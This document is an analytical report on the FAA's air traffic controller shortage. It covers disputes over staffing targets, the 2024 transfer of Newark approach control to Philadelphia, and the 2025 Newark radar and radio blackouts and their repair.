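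NATCA rejected the study the same day and called the finance model "the root cause of the staffing crisis." Its then president, Santa (2023), had made this argument at greater length to a Senate subcommittee two years earlier. His testimony, *Addressing Close Calls to Improve Aviation Safety*, showed that the FAA's planned headcount had fallen along with its actual workforce. The 2009 plan called for about 15,400 to 15,700 controllers and trainees over the following decade. The planned number was about 14,800 by 2013 and under 14,000 by 2019. It rose above 15,400 again in 2023, while Congress was considering whether to make the FAA use the joint targets.

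These two accounts can both be largely right. Officials set the hiring goal by considering budgets and how many people they can train, as well as the model's output. The FAA could therefore meet its hiring goals in many years, as Santa said it had, and still fall far short of the model's figure. The committee also found that before 2023, the FAA's ten-year hiring plans showed no intention of reversing the losses. NATCA has good reason to complain about the planning, but that doesn't establish that 14,633 is the right target.

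The committee preferred the finance target because of the methods' relative strengths, but it did not establish that the target is right. It lacked the data to test whether facilities staffed to either target worked safely and efficiently. The FAA went further than the committee in its 2026 plan, which states that the study found the old models "valid and sound."

The FAA had used the joint target in its 2025 plan. In May 2026 it lowered the availability factor to 1.87 and the target to 12,563. Lynch (2026), in *FAA Cuts Certified Controller Targets in Latest Plan*, put the reduction at 2,000 positions. The new factor alone would lower the target from 14,633 to about 12,790. The FAA described the new factor as a more accurate assessment of controllers' time, and it falls between the two earlier factors. Still, the lower target cut the calculated shortage by about 2,000 without adding any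 certified controllers.

### Too many in some places, too few in others

The national total also does not show how unevenly controllers are spread. Since at least 2010, about 30 percent of facilities have been more than 10 percent below the finance office's staffing targets, and about 30 percent have been more than 10 percent above them. In September 2025 the facility at Reading, Pennsylvania, had 17 certified controllers for a target of 11, while the tower at Teterboro, New Jersey, had 16 for a target of 28.

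The worst gaps were at the facilities that matter most to airlines. A 2023 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found 20 of 26 critical facilities below the FAA's threshold of 85 percent of full staffing. Miami's tower was at 66 percent and N90, the New York TRACON, at 54 percent. Two years later the tower in Atlanta, the world's busiest airport, was 17 percent below full staffing, according to Georgia Tech's *National Report Urges FAA Overhaul Air Traffic Controller Hiring and Training* (2025). The National Academies committee counted 19 large facilities at least 15 percent below target. These were 6 percent of all facilities but accounted for 27 percent of commercial operations and 40 percent of all delays.

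Moving existing controllers would be quicker than training new ones. At least 1,700 controllers qualified for tower or TRACON work were at facilities more than 15 percent over their targets, and those willing to move could requalify in about 18 months. But in an average year since 2016, only 218 controllers transferred out of facilities that were at least 10 percent overstaffed, and only 45 of them went to places more than 10 percent understaffed. Transfers are voluntary, many of the understaffed facilities are in expensive areas, and a controller who does well at a quiet tower may not qualify at a busy one. Transfers can't help en route centers, which handle traffic between airports, because none of them is more than 10 percent overstaffed.

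### How the shortage built up

According to the National Academies study, the FAA lost an average of 1,330 controllers and trainees a year from 2013 to 2023 and hired 1,210. The annual gap of 120 was small relative to the workforce, but the number of certified controllers fell by about 950 over those 11 years.

Retirement was the largest single cause of controller losses. The controllers hired to replace those fired in 1981 had joined at about the same time, so many of them also retired around the same time. The latest wave of retirements peaked at 706 in 2015 and had dropped to 185 by 2024.

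The FAA repeatedly stopped hiring. Automatic federal budget cuts in 2013 led it to freeze recruitment and close its training academy in Oklahoma City from March to December. Santa testified that the agency hired 554 trainees that year instead of the planned 1,315, then raised the next year's target by only 23. GAO found that the FAA fell about 1,200 hires short of its plans for 2013 to 2015.

A 35-day government shutdown that began in December 2018 halted hiring and training again, and the FAA missed that year's original target by about 400. The pandemic then closed the academy for four months in 2020 and kept it at reduced capacity until 2022. In 2021 the FAA hired about 500 people, against an original goal of 910. Facilities also kept as few people in the room as possible, so on-the-job training slowed or stopped. The inspector general's auditors found that these pauses stretched over nearly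 two years.

Each interruption affects staffing long after it ends, because someone who would have started training in 2020 would have been certified in 2023 or later. In fiscal 2023, with the academy open and hiring recovering, the FAA gained a net 15 certified controllers, according to NATCA's *Congress Must Pass FAA Reauthorization with Controller Staffing Fix* (2024).

Hiring more people doesn't produce proportionally more controllers. The failure rate at the FAA's academy rose from 7 percent in 2010 to about 50 percent in 2017, according to a National Academies committee. The committee suggested that larger classes may force the FAA to accept applicants with lower test scores. GAO's data fit this explanation. Among applicants who received a tentative offer, 33 percent of those with a perfect score on the aptitude test had been certified or were still in training at the end of the period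 GAO studied, compared with 9 percent of those who scored between 80 and 85.

Many applicants never reach the academy. In GAO's sample, 45 percent of applicants who accepted a tentative offer did not complete the medical and security screening. When the first psychological test leads to a further evaluation, that step alone has taken more than two years on average.

### What one year's hires produce

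GAO followed 3,964 people who had applied between 2017 and 2022 and started at the FAA academy, and 34 percent of them did not finish. At that rate, if the FAA hired 2,000 beginners in a year, which is close to its total for fiscal 2025, about 1,320 would graduate and go to a facility.

Another 14 percent of GAO's graduates left during on-the-job training. That would bring the class down to about 1,140, or 57 percent of those who started. The final number would probably be lower, because GAO counted people who were still in training as successes. But some recruits have already worked as controllers, often in the military, and most of them skip the academy. If they made up a fifth of the class, as they did in 2023, and failed at the rates the National Academies committee found for such hires, the total would be about 1,250 to 1,310.

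Controllers usually need two to three years of training or more to certify. The committee estimated that the time from tentative job offer to certification averaged at least 4.8 years for an en route center and 5.5 years for the largest towers and TRACONs, because most controllers at those towers and TRACONs first certify at a smaller facility and then transfer. People offered jobs in 2025 would therefore start to become certified in about 2027 or 2028, but many would not reach the busiest facilities until 2030 or 2031.

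Meanwhile, the FAA expects to lose 760 certified controllers in fiscal 2026 and 842 in fiscal 2028 through retirement, resignation, promotion and other moves. If it hired 2,000 beginners and lost about 800 certified controllers every year, its certified workforce would eventually grow by about 340 a year. At that pace, it would take nearly 12 years to make up the shortfall of 3,940 certified controllers against the joint target, but less than five to make up the shortfall of 1,549 against the finance target.

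### Overtime, combined positions and fewer flights

When facilities have been short of staff, the FAA has asked controllers to work more hours, given each of them more to do, and accepted fewer aircraft.

Controllers averaged 167 hours of overtime in 2024, equal to about 21 eight-hour shifts and roughly four times as much as in 2013, according to Shepardson (2025), in *FAA air traffic overtime costs soar as hiring lags, report says*. The FAA's overtime bill rose from $53 million in 2013 to $259 million in 2025.

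Many controllers work six-day weeks, but most of them can't be doing so all year. A letter from members of Congress, released by the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026), repeated a NATCA figure that more than 41 percent of certified controllers work ten-hour days, six days a week. If 41 percent worked 20 hours of overtime a week for 46 weeks, they would log about 4 million overtime hours, but the entire workforce logged 2.2 million in 2024.

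Santa told the Senate that facilities also combine positions, so one controller divides their attention between jobs that two people would normally do. He said facilities more often slow traffic down. In the summer of 2023, the FAA reduced traffic in the New York area because it had too few controllers.

Overtime also rose at facilities that were not understaffed, while the average time a controller spent on position fell from 4.68 hours per shift in 2008 to 4.01 in 2025. The FAA blames schedules that local managers draw up by hand. It argues that modern scheduling software could raise the average to five hours, which would provide the working time its staffing targets call for.

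Increasing time on position from four hours to five would add 25 percent, but some of the spare time falls at night or in other quiet periods, when facilities must still be staffed, and the FAA can't move those hours to the morning rush. Some of it may also go to duties that the records miss. The FAA would need to know how much of the spare time falls on shifts it could rearrange. It began testing a scheduling program with NATCA in 2012 but never got it into general use.

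### How strong is the link to safety?

Short staffing is likely to make the system less safe, because tired people make more mistakes and a controller covering two positions has more to keep track of. In 2024, a panel of sleep experts commissioned by the FAA recommended more rest between shifts, and the agency ordered longer breaks.

But much of the fatigue comes from how controllers arrange their weeks. Many facilities use schedules in which each shift starts earlier than the last, and the week often ends with a midnight shift worked on little sleep. Many controllers like these schedules because they squeeze the work into fewer days and leave at least 80 hours off before the next week. The schedules would tire people even at a fully staffed facility. The National Academies committee could not separate the effect of the schedules from that of understaffing, partly because the FAA had not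 done research on staffing and safety that an earlier committee recommended in 2014.

Accident statistics are inconclusive. Several close calls in early 2023 prompted an FAA safety alert, but the rates of close calls in the air and on runways were similar to those before the pandemic. The inspector general's audit that year warned of a risk to the continuity of air traffic operations, which is different from a measured rise in dangerous errors.

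The committee proposed comparing close calls at facilities near their staffing targets with those at facilities well above or below them. The FAA holds confidential reports that would make this possible, but the committee did not have them. Even this comparison could miss a real danger, because the FAA limits the number of flights a facility handles when it is short of people. An understaffed facility may therefore have no more close calls than a well-staffed one, and the shortage would show up as delays. A study of individual controllers would reveal more. It could check whether they make more errors on a sixth straight day of work or when covering two positions.

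## July 2024: moving Newark's approach controllers to Philadelphia

The shortage was especially disruptive at N90, the New York TRACON on Long Island. Behm (2026), the Department of Transportation's deputy inspector general, told Congress that short staffing there led to 170 traffic reductions between August 2021 and August 2022, or about three a week. Delays around New York also tend to spread. GAO estimated in 2008 that 40 percent of delays nationwide originated in some way from the area, according to a July 2024 article on N90 in The Air Current.

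By then N90 had only 61 percent of its authorized staff. It divided its airspace into five areas, and the one around Newark had 33 certified controllers out of 63, or 52 percent, far below the FAA's 85 percent threshold.

On July 28, 2024, the FAA moved control of Newark's airspace to Area C in Philadelphia. The agency wanted to solve a staffing problem, but it left the radar processing on Long Island, so Newark's controllers became dependent on a telecommunications link.

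### Why the FAA moved the work

The FAA (2025) later named N90's "persistent low staffing levels and low training success rate" as factors in the decision, but gave no figure for the success rate. The FAA also argued that controllers could live more cheaply near Philadelphia than on Long Island, according to Newsday (2025). Franklin McIntosh, the acting head of the FAA's air traffic operations, told Congress that too few controllers wanted to work at N90, as reported in Bloomberg's *Watchdog Probing Newark Air Traffic Move Following Outages* (2025).

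Under the FAA's plan, experienced controllers from Long Island would train a new group in Philadelphia and could return after two years. N90 would use the space they left behind to build up its other areas. All the controllers certified on Newark's airspace worked on Long Island, so the plan depended on enough of them moving.

The FAA could reasonably expect a cheaper region to attract more recruits, but it had less reason to expect that more of them would pass. The Air Current found no historical data to support that claim. Newark's airspace has over 1,200 flights a day in a small area, and if trainees had been failing because it was hard to learn, moving them to Philadelphia would not help. The move might help if the problem was N90's recruits or its teaching, but the same people would be teaching in Philadelphia.

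### Seventeen notices and 12 transfers

The FAA told NATCA of its plan in a two-page letter on August 21, 2020. The agency completed an engineering plan about a month before that year's presidential election, according to documents described in Skores's CNN article *Thousands of flights were delayed at Newark Airport* (2025). The idea therefore dates from the first Trump administration, although the Biden administration carried it out.

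The FAA first assured controllers that it would not make anyone relocate. It later tried to force transfers, gave up, and offered larger payments to volunteers. The offer eventually reached $100,000 for some employees, but only seven controllers volunteered, according to *Audit*, a Newsday report on the inspector general's review of the move (Brodsky, 2026). The FAA then sent forced reassignment notices to 17 others.

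Seven members of Congress from both parties wrote to the FAA asking it to withdraw the notices (Office of Rep. Tom Suozzi, *Reps. Suozzi and D'Esposito Lead Letter to FAA Demanding Rescission of Plan*, 2024). One of the 17 was about to marry and would spend the first two years of the marriage away from his wife. Another had a daughter with cerebral palsy who needed daily care. The letter argued that controllers cut off from family and friends would be under more stress and might do their jobs less well. Joe Segretto, whom the release lists as "President, NY TRACON", said the FAA was making controllers choose between their careers and their families. NATCA also opposed the transfers and predicted that they would make the shortage worse.

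The members of Congress also disputed how understaffed the Newark area was. They wrote that the same 33 certified controllers were 80 percent of full staffing, which implies a target of about 41 instead of 63. They also wrote that trainees were certifying quickly, while the FAA said that too few succeeded, but neither side gave a pass rate.

News reports have given the number of relocated controllers as both 12 and 17. Seventeen controllers received forced relocation notices, but officials ultimately reported 12 transfers. Shepardson (2025) wrote for Reuters that the FAA "required" 17 controllers to move, which matches the number of notices rather than the number of transfers.

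The Air Current (2025) reported that the FAA had asked 14 relocated controllers to extend their stay in Philadelphia. There can't have been 14 left in October 2025 if only 12 had ever moved, and six transfers had retired or left by then. The 12 therefore probably excludes the seven volunteers. Adding them gives 19 people, and subtracting the six leaves 13, close to The Air Current's 14.

### A radar picture sent from Long Island

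When N90 handled Newark, the STARS computers were close to the controllers who used them. After the move, the radar picture had to travel from those computers to Philadelphia over telecommunications lines, some of them copper. FLYING's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace* reports that Area C's radio communications also came through New York.

The link had a backup, but the Department of Transportation attributed the second 2025 blackout to the failure of both the primary and redundant communication systems. Philadelphia had no STARS hub of its own for Newark, so it could not produce the radar picture locally when the feed from New York failed.

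A second line helps only if it rarely fails at the same time as the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line is down 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If the failures are independent, both lines will be down together for about 30 seconds a year. But if 1 percent of each line's downtime comes from a fault that hits both, such as a damaged cable or faulty shared equipment, Newark's controllers will lose their radar picture for more than five minutes a year. A third line would do little to reduce that time unless it avoided the shared fault.

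In May 2025 the FAA announced that it would add three high-bandwidth connections between New York and Philadelphia, replace copper with fiber, and install a temporary backup system in Philadelphia during the switch. It would also build a STARS hub there, so that Area C would no longer depend on the one in New York.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA should have set up a new radar system in Philadelphia from the start instead of relaying the signal there, according to WHYY's *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport*. Duffy had a political interest in blaming the previous administration, and had defended the decision to move the work. But he is probably right that a new system was practical. The FAA announced the hub in May 2025 and aimed to finish it by the end of that summer, according to the Department of Transportation, whereas almost four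 years had passed between the letter to NATCA and the move.

A local hub would remove the dependence on computers at another facility and on the link that carried their output. It could still lose its data, because radar reports from the New York area would have to reach Philadelphia. WHYY's *Air traffic control system must be improved to prevent problems* reported that some of the lines between New York and Newark's airport were also copper, and the FAA planned to improve those later.

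Keeping the controllers on Long Island would have avoided the link. Representative Laura Gillen, whose district includes N90, wants the FAA to move them back. She argues that controllers who lose contact with an aircraft could then call across the room to colleagues handling Kennedy and LaGuardia. This would be useful if a fault affected only Newark's equipment, because those colleagues could still see the traffic and might be able to reach the pilots. It would help much less if the shared computers failed and everyone in the room lost radar. In a May 2025 letter, Representative Mikie Sherrill asked the FAA whether it had evaluated moving them back (Sherrill, 2025).

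### Warnings before the blackouts

In the months after the move, controllers anonymously reported trouble receiving communications from New York, according to FLYING. The magazine also cited a New York Times report that controllers working Newark's airspace had complained of equipment problems for years, so the move can't have caused all of them.

These anonymous reports are good evidence that the people using the link knew it was unreliable before April 2025. They don't show how often it failed, or who at the FAA read them and decided the operation could continue. Duffy said the lines feeding the data were already "well-known to be error-prone" when the FAA made the move. If he is right, the agency had reason to worry even before the controllers' reports.

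The FAA had considered the danger at some point. On May 9, 2025, the day of the second blackout, CNN published an article headlined "Internal FAA Report Downplayed Risks of Data Outage Affecting Newark Air Traffic Controllers". Gillen submitted the article for the record of a hearing six days later. That record is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2025).

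### The inspector general's audit

Duffy asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to investigate, and the office announced an audit on July 28, 2025, exactly a year after the move. The office planned to examine the FAA's planning and risk assessments, and how the agency had responded to the move's effects on delays, cancellations and safety incidents.

The auditors concluded that the FAA had moved the controllers without a comprehensive staffing strategy. They wrote, in a passage Brodsky quotes, that the agency "did not have a clear plan" to staff Philadelphia adequately. The incentives had attracted too few volunteers, and the FAA had shared little information about the relocation. The project had suffered from delays and rushed deadlines. The transfers had worsened the shortage on Long Island, as NATCA had predicted.

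The project cost nearly $40 million in capital spending, and the inspector general expected its personnel costs to exceed $30 million. The FAA could have spent some of that money on recruiting and training controllers for N90, but N90's record gives little reason to think money alone would have fixed its shortage.

The auditors drew no clear link between the staff transfers and the blackouts, but they found that telecommunications outages at the Philadelphia facility rose 28 percent after the relocation. Without the underlying counts, it is hard to tell how much of this was chance, since a rise from 25 outages to 32, for example, would also be 28 percent. Some increase was likely anyway, because Philadelphia had taken on a large operation that depended on a distant feed. Comparing Philadelphia with other TRACONs over the same period would help separate the effect of the move from a general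 decline in old equipment.

The relocation contributed to the blackouts, even without a clear link to the transfers themselves, because it made the communications line that failed essential. Moving 12 people did not damage the line, but the FAA had moved Newark's controllers and left its computers behind. According to Newsday, the faulty line ran between Westbury and Philadelphia, and technicians installed it after the controllers moved.

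FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Gillen at a hearing on December 1, 2026, that he agreed with the report's findings. Galen Munroe, a NATCA spokesman, said the audit confirmed that the transfer plan was flawed and that moving airspace and employees does not solve a wider shortage.

### More trainees, fewer certified controllers

The FAA has a better case on trainees. It told The Air Current in November 2025 that 24 people were training for Newark's airspace, compared with none before the relocation. But members of Congress had praised trainees in May 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's claim of none unless the FAA was counting only trainees in Philadelphia or the members meant trainees in N90's other areas.

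The number of fully certified controllers fell. The table combines the FAA's counts with a target of 38 controllers for Area C from WHYY's *Newark airport problems and recent crashes put focus on air traffic controller*.

| Date | Certified controllers | In training | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, at the move | 33 (on Long Island) | 0, according to the FAA | 52% of 63 |
| May 2025 | 22 | 21, including supervisors | 58% of 38 |
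| June 2025 | 22 | 22 | 58% of 38 |
| November 2025 | about 21, if the target was still 38 | 24 | 54% |

The FAA almost certainly used a lower target for the 54 percent figure than for the 52 percent figure, so the two are not directly comparable, although The Air Current reported them as nearly no change. Under the old target of 63, 54 percent would be 34 certified controllers, and Area C is very unlikely to have gone from 22 to 34 in five months while experienced people were leaving. It may be fairer to measure both periods against the target of about 41 that the members of Congress had used. On that basis, certified staffing fell from 80 percent before the move to between 50 and 60 percent after it.

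The certified count leaves out trainees, some of whom do useful work. In May 2025, ten of the 21 people in training were certified on at least one position, and three of them on more than one. Even so, the FAA scheduled as few as three controllers an hour in Area C on the evening of May 12, NPR (2025) reported. The New York Times had put the target for that period at 14, which NPR could not confirm.

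The FAA had promised the controllers who moved from Long Island that they could return in July 2026, but Area C still needed them because new controllers take so long to certify. Under an agreement dated October 24, 2025, the FAA asked 14 of them to stay two more years. In exchange, they would keep their daily living allowance and receive priority to transfer afterward to any facility in the country.

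Suppose Area C had 21 certified controllers at that point, including those 14. To reach 85 percent of its target of 38, it would need about 32. If everyone stayed, 11 of the 24 trainees would have to succeed. If all 14 went home, Area C would have seven certified controllers left and would be one short even if every trainee succeeded.

In November 2025 The Air Current judged that the strategy was working, but more slowly than the FAA had expected. But in a later audit, the inspector general found that the extra incentives had failed to keep the transferred controllers in Philadelphia, and that staffing there was nearly 50 percent below target. Six of the transferred controllers had returned to Long Island, where N90 was also still short of staff. The trainees may still fill the gap in Philadelphia, but in the meantime the FAA was limiting flights at Newark to what the available controllers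 could handle.

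## April to June 2025: the Newark radar and radio outages

The radar feed from Long Island first failed a month after the move. On August 27, 2024, a controller in Area C lost radar for about 90 seconds, partly because an outside technician had accidentally cut a data line, as Kelly reported in *How Lost Radar and Silent Radios Have Upended Newark Air Travel* (2025), an article in The New York Times. The controller was handling half a dozen aircraft. He told the pilots over the radio that he had lost radar contact and tried to direct them from memory. By the time radar returned, one flight was well inside LaGuardia's airspace, over the Hudson River. The controller, who had decades of experience, retired within days.

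On September 2 the feed failed at least three more times because it could not carry the data fast enough, and symbols froze on the screens. The Air Current reported that the FAA had known of the bandwidth risk beforehand and that a fix would take months. Dave Spero, president of the technicians' union, blamed the data's route. The data went from Newark to Long Island and then to Philadelphia, and trouble at other sites could overload the feed on the way. On November 6 the controllers lost all of their radio frequencies, and Newark's airspace closed for nearly an hour, according to Flying.

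After these early failures, controllers asked the FAA to send them fewer aircraft and the FAA refused, according to an Area C controller who spoke anonymously in NPR's *Disbelief, then fury* (2025).

### Three line failures in two weeks

On the afternoon of Monday, April 28, 2025, a controller in Area C shouted that he had lost his radar. Some of his colleagues could still see their aircraft, but their radios had stopped working. Newark's approach controllers were handling about 15 to 20 flights at the time, according to an estimate the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 made for *Inside the multi-day meltdown at Newark airport*, a CNN reconstruction by Muntean, Marsh and colleagues.

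The main line carrying data from Long Island had failed. The Department of Transportation attributed the failure to a burnt copper wire, FLYING reported. The backup line "did not kick in like it was designed to do," the FAA's Franklin McIntosh told a Senate panel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025).

Duffy explained why the backup line also failed at a press conference on May 12, which appears in full in Rev's *Newark Air Traffic Update*. The FAA's equipment is too old to handle data as fast as a modern line delivers it, so the agency has to slow the data down. When the main line failed and the data switched to the backup, the system did not slow it enough, and the backup line overloaded and went down.

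Duffy was summarizing an engineering problem for reporters, and he checked with McIntosh that he had it about right. But his explanation is plausible, and the problem he described resembles the bandwidth trouble of the previous September. His explanation also suggests that more lines alone would not have prevented the blackout, because a system that sent data too fast for one backup line would probably have overloaded a second one too.

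At 3:55 a.m. on Friday, May 9, the main line failed and the backup overloaded again, and the screens went dark for about 90 seconds. Few aircraft are in the air at that hour, and the White House said the blackout had no operational impact.

That night the FAA installed a software update to correct the switch to the backup line. On Sunday morning, May 11, the main line failed for the third time. The backup worked, and the controllers kept both radar and radio. They still stopped traffic at Newark for about 45 minutes because of what had followed the first two failures.

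| | April 28, afternoon | May 9, 3:55 a.m. | May 11, morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Backup line | Overloaded | Overloaded | Worked |
| Time without radar | About 90 seconds | About 90 seconds | None |
| Time without radio | About 30 seconds, perhaps 60 | About 30 seconds | None |
| Immediate effect on traffic | FAA slowed arrivals and departures | Little | 45-minute stop |

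Area C also lost its radio frequencies for about two seconds on May 19, according to the FAA. Duffy later called this static on the line.

### Thirty, 60 or 90 seconds

News reports and officials gave different lengths for the April blackout, mostly because they were timing different things. Duffy first said 30 seconds, then 30 to 90. He reconciled the figures on May 12 and again on May 28, in a speech that American Rhetoric published (Duffy (2025), in *Update on the Situation at Newark Liberty International Airport*). The telecommunications failure left controllers without radios or radar for 30 seconds. The radar displays then took another 60 seconds to restart, so controllers had no radar for 90 seconds in total.

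The length of the radar outage is well established, but accounts differ on how long the radios were out. Duffy said on May 12 that the frequencies came back "almost immediately." CNN's source said controllers could not talk to pilots for a minute. *Newark radar failure left controllers blind for 90 seconds* (Versprille, 2025), the first report of the blackout, stated that both radar and radio were out for nearly 90 seconds.

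Recordings from the website LiveATC.net show that Duffy had the order right. Controllers told pilots over the radio that they had no radar, so at least some of them had a working radio while their radar was still out. The recordings are less useful for working out how long the radios were down. One United crew arriving from New Orleans called the controller five times before getting an answer, which could have taken either 30 seconds or 60. Kelly's witnesses, who were in the room and had no obvious reason to play the failure down, also put the radio loss at 30 seconds. That is probably the best estimate, although some positions may have been cut off for longer than others.

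### What controllers and pilots did

Pilots who lose contact with a controller first keep flying the path they were last assigned. If they still can't reach a controller, they announce their positions to all nearby aircraft, as pilots do at small airports without a tower. WHYY described this procedure after the second blackout.

How well the first step works depends on the last instruction the pilot received. A pilot cleared to descend to 6,000 feet will level off and stay there. A pilot on a published arrival route has a path to follow for some time. But a pilot told only to fly a heading will continue straight past the point where the controller meant to order a turn. That may be how the flight in August 2024 ended up over the Hudson.

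The April recordings show a controller giving the safer kinds of instruction as soon as he could speak. He told a United flight from Charleston that radar contact was lost and that it should "stay on the arrival and maintain 6000." This gave the flight a known route and a fixed altitude, neither of which depended on radar. When the flight's symbol reappeared, it was in the wrong place, so the controller could not immediately trust the restored radar display.

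When the pilot of a smaller aircraft asked to enter the airspace around Newark, another controller refused, said that radar service was over, and told the pilot to call the tower when closer. The tower could help aircraft near the airport but could not take over the airspace farther out.

Controllers whose radios had failed made frantic calls to their counterparts in New York, asking them to keep aircraft out of Newark's airspace. The fault was in the link to Philadelphia, so the New York controllers, on Long Island, presumably still had radar and radios. But they could only hold back aircraft that had not yet entered Newark's airspace. Duffy said the failure also briefly interrupted the phone line, so some of these calls may have been delayed.

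Other facilities had little idea what was happening during the radio failure of November 2024. Flying quotes a controller in Teterboro's tower who was hearing that five sectors had no radios while aircraft were turning all over the sky. When the frequencies returned, a Newark approach controller named three United flights and asked whether anyone else could hear him.

A failure in Denver on May 12, 2025 was easier to handle. Both transmitters covering one piece of airspace went down for about 90 seconds, but controllers relayed instructions to pilots on another frequency, according to the FAA's statement in NPR's *Denver air traffic controllers had 2-minute communications outage, FAA official says* (2025). Some of Newark's controllers had no such alternative on April 28. Kelly's witnesses said they could do nothing but hope until the radios came back.

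One of Versprille's sources similarly said that there are no fail-safes and controllers must wait for the equipment to recover. This is roughly true for controllers but too bleak for the system as a whole, because pilots still had their clearances and could see some of the traffic themselves.

### How far an aircraft flies in 90 seconds

At 250 knots an aircraft covers a little over 2 nautical miles in 30 seconds and about 6 in 90 seconds, which is twice the 3-mile minimum separation near an airport. The table shows how much separation two aircraft would lose if nobody gave them a new instruction.

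| Both aircraft at 250 knots | Gap lost in 30 seconds | Gap lost in 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Flying head-on | 4.2 miles | 12.5 miles |
| Equally far from a point where their paths cross at right angles | 2.9 miles | 8.8 miles |
| One behind the other | 0 | 0 |

Two aircraft 3 miles apart and flying directly toward each other at the same altitude would meet in under 22 seconds, before the radios came back. If they were 12 miles apart when the screens went dark, they would meet just before the radar returned.

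But controllers rarely leave two aircraft in that position. Opposing streams usually fly at different altitudes, so they can cross safely without further instructions. Aircraft lined up to land mostly follow one another, and one flying 30 knots faster than the aircraft ahead gains only three quarters of a mile in 90 seconds. The dangerous pairs are those that needed an instruction the controller had not yet given, such as a turn due in the next half minute. Between 15 and 20 aircraft make 105 to 190 possible pairs, but that count does not show how many needed a turn.

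The first 30 seconds were worse than the 60 that followed, because controllers whose radios were dead could not give pilots corrections. If some radios were out for a full minute, as CNN's source said, two aircraft flying head-on could have come more than 8 miles closer together in that time.

Duffy said the planes were not going to crash, because crews can see other traffic on their own equipment, according to Fox Business' *Newark air traffic controllers lost radar, radio communications with planes*. The airliners' onboard collision-avoidance units (TCAS) would indeed have kept working through the blackout. But TCAS is a last defense, and an air traffic system that depends on it has lost most of its safety margin.

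Dennis Tajer of the Allied Pilots Association, a union, said the blackouts were not the impending disaster some people were suggesting, because controllers and pilots train for such failures. Michael McCormick, a former controller who teaches air traffic management at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, found the danger hard to judge. He said that short outages are common but there is usually a backup, and that 90 seconds without radar is "a long time" (AviationPros' *Newark Controllers Fear for Safety at Airport*).

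A collision in any single blackout was therefore unlikely, but the risk depended on where the aircraft were when the blackout began. The second blackout came before dawn by chance. The controllers had been through failures on at least five days in less than nine months, so their fear of an accident was reasonable even though no aircraft had collided.

### Six controllers fewer

The FAA fixed the equipment the same day, April 28, but continued to slow traffic. In a statement that day, it said the telecommunications and equipment problems "have been resolved but now there are staffing issues" in Philadelphia.

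At least five controllers had gone on 45-day trauma leave. One had made it to his car before breaking into tears, and a colleague had found a trainee shaking in the hallway. Another person on duty had heart palpitations, according to Versprille. Area C had 22 certified controllers. With five on trauma leave and one on medical leave, 16 remained, less than half the number normally needed to cover every shift, according to Kelly's sources.

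Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, told customers that over 20 percent of Newark's controllers had "walked off the job." The figure is about right, since five of 22 is 23 percent, but the description is inaccurate. NATCA said the controllers were entitled to the time off, and CNN's source said the regulations allow leave after a traumatic event. Controllers on this kind of leave may also be unable to return when they choose. For example, the man who wept in his car first needed clearance from a mental health professional.

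A line failure of 30 seconds led to about 160 missed shifts, assuming the five people on leave for 45 days would each have worked five days a week. The FAA could not borrow replacements. McIntosh said that certifying on this airspace had taken an average of two and a half years, and that the agency hoped to cut this to between one and two. Even a veteran from another busy airport would need up to a year.

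The leave was only one cause of the delays, some of which began before it. On-time departures from Newark had started to fall by April 26, two days before the blackout, according to figures the analytics firm Cirium gave CNN. One runway was closed for construction, and the Northeast was having a spell of stormy weather. Flightradar24 counted 885 canceled Newark flights in roughly the first week after the blackout, but noted that air traffic control had not caused all of them. United canceled some of them in advance, after it cut 35 round trips a day.

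Flights were delayed on May 9 and May 12 even though the equipment was working. On May 9, some arrivals were running more than four hours late, and the FAA named weather as the main factor and staffing as a second one. On May 12, delays averaged over an hour and a half, and an FAA spokesperson blamed the controller shortage, made worse by the trauma leave, as WHYY (2025) reported.

The runway's share is easier to estimate from the hourly limits that the FAA set on May 20, which were 56 flights during construction and 68 at other times. Kirby had said that the FAA gave United a maximum of 77. The construction limit was 21 flights an hour below that figure. Construction accounts for 12 of those flights, the difference between the two limits, and staffing and equipment account for the other nine. The trauma leave can explain only part of the nine, because Area C was far below its staffing target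 before anyone went on leave, and the FAA planned to keep the limit of 68 until late October.

The trauma leave therefore disrupted flights most in May and early June, during the runway construction. Leave that began on April 28 would end on about June 12, and the FAA expected daily work on the runway to end on June 15, so an improvement in mid-June would not show which had mattered more. But the disruption had already begun to ease by late May, when most of the missing controllers were still away, because the FAA had cut the number of flights to what the remaining controllers could handle (WHYY's *Is air traffic out of control?*).

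### The repairs

The software update of May 9 was the quickest repair and probably the most important, because it addressed the reason the backup had failed twice. The software switches the data to another line without human approval, but it controls only the path the data takes and cannot turn an aircraft.

The update worked on May 11, but controllers still stopped traffic, which Duffy called an abundance of caution. It was also sensible, because the backup had failed in both of its previous tests and had worked only once since. Months earlier, the FAA had refused when controllers asked for fewer aircraft. The blackouts gave them more influence over how much traffic they took, at least that morning, when they could halt arrivals and departures at one of the country's busiest airports while their screens were still working.

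McIntosh told the Senate on May 14 that the FAA had also added a third communications line, according to Claims Journal's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). The FAA replaced copper lines with fiber at Newark, Kennedy and LaGuardia, and planned to test the new lines for one or two weeks before using them. Verizon laid a new fiber line between New York and Philadelphia, where the trouble had been, within about 30 days of the first blackout.

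On July 3 the FAA switched Newark's data to the new fiber network, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Announces Completion of Another Major Milestone* (2025). The network has two separate paths, so that damage to one should leave the other working. Both could still fail at once, and in September 2026 the Philadelphia facility lost its main and backup lines together, as Funk (2026) reported in *Air traffic control calamity disrupting hundreds of US flights*.

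Duffy acknowledged that the FAA would still have to slow down the data sent over fiber for the old equipment at the receiving end, so fiber improved speed less than its capacity would suggest. Controllers would get the same radar picture as before, but it would be less likely to disappear from their screens.

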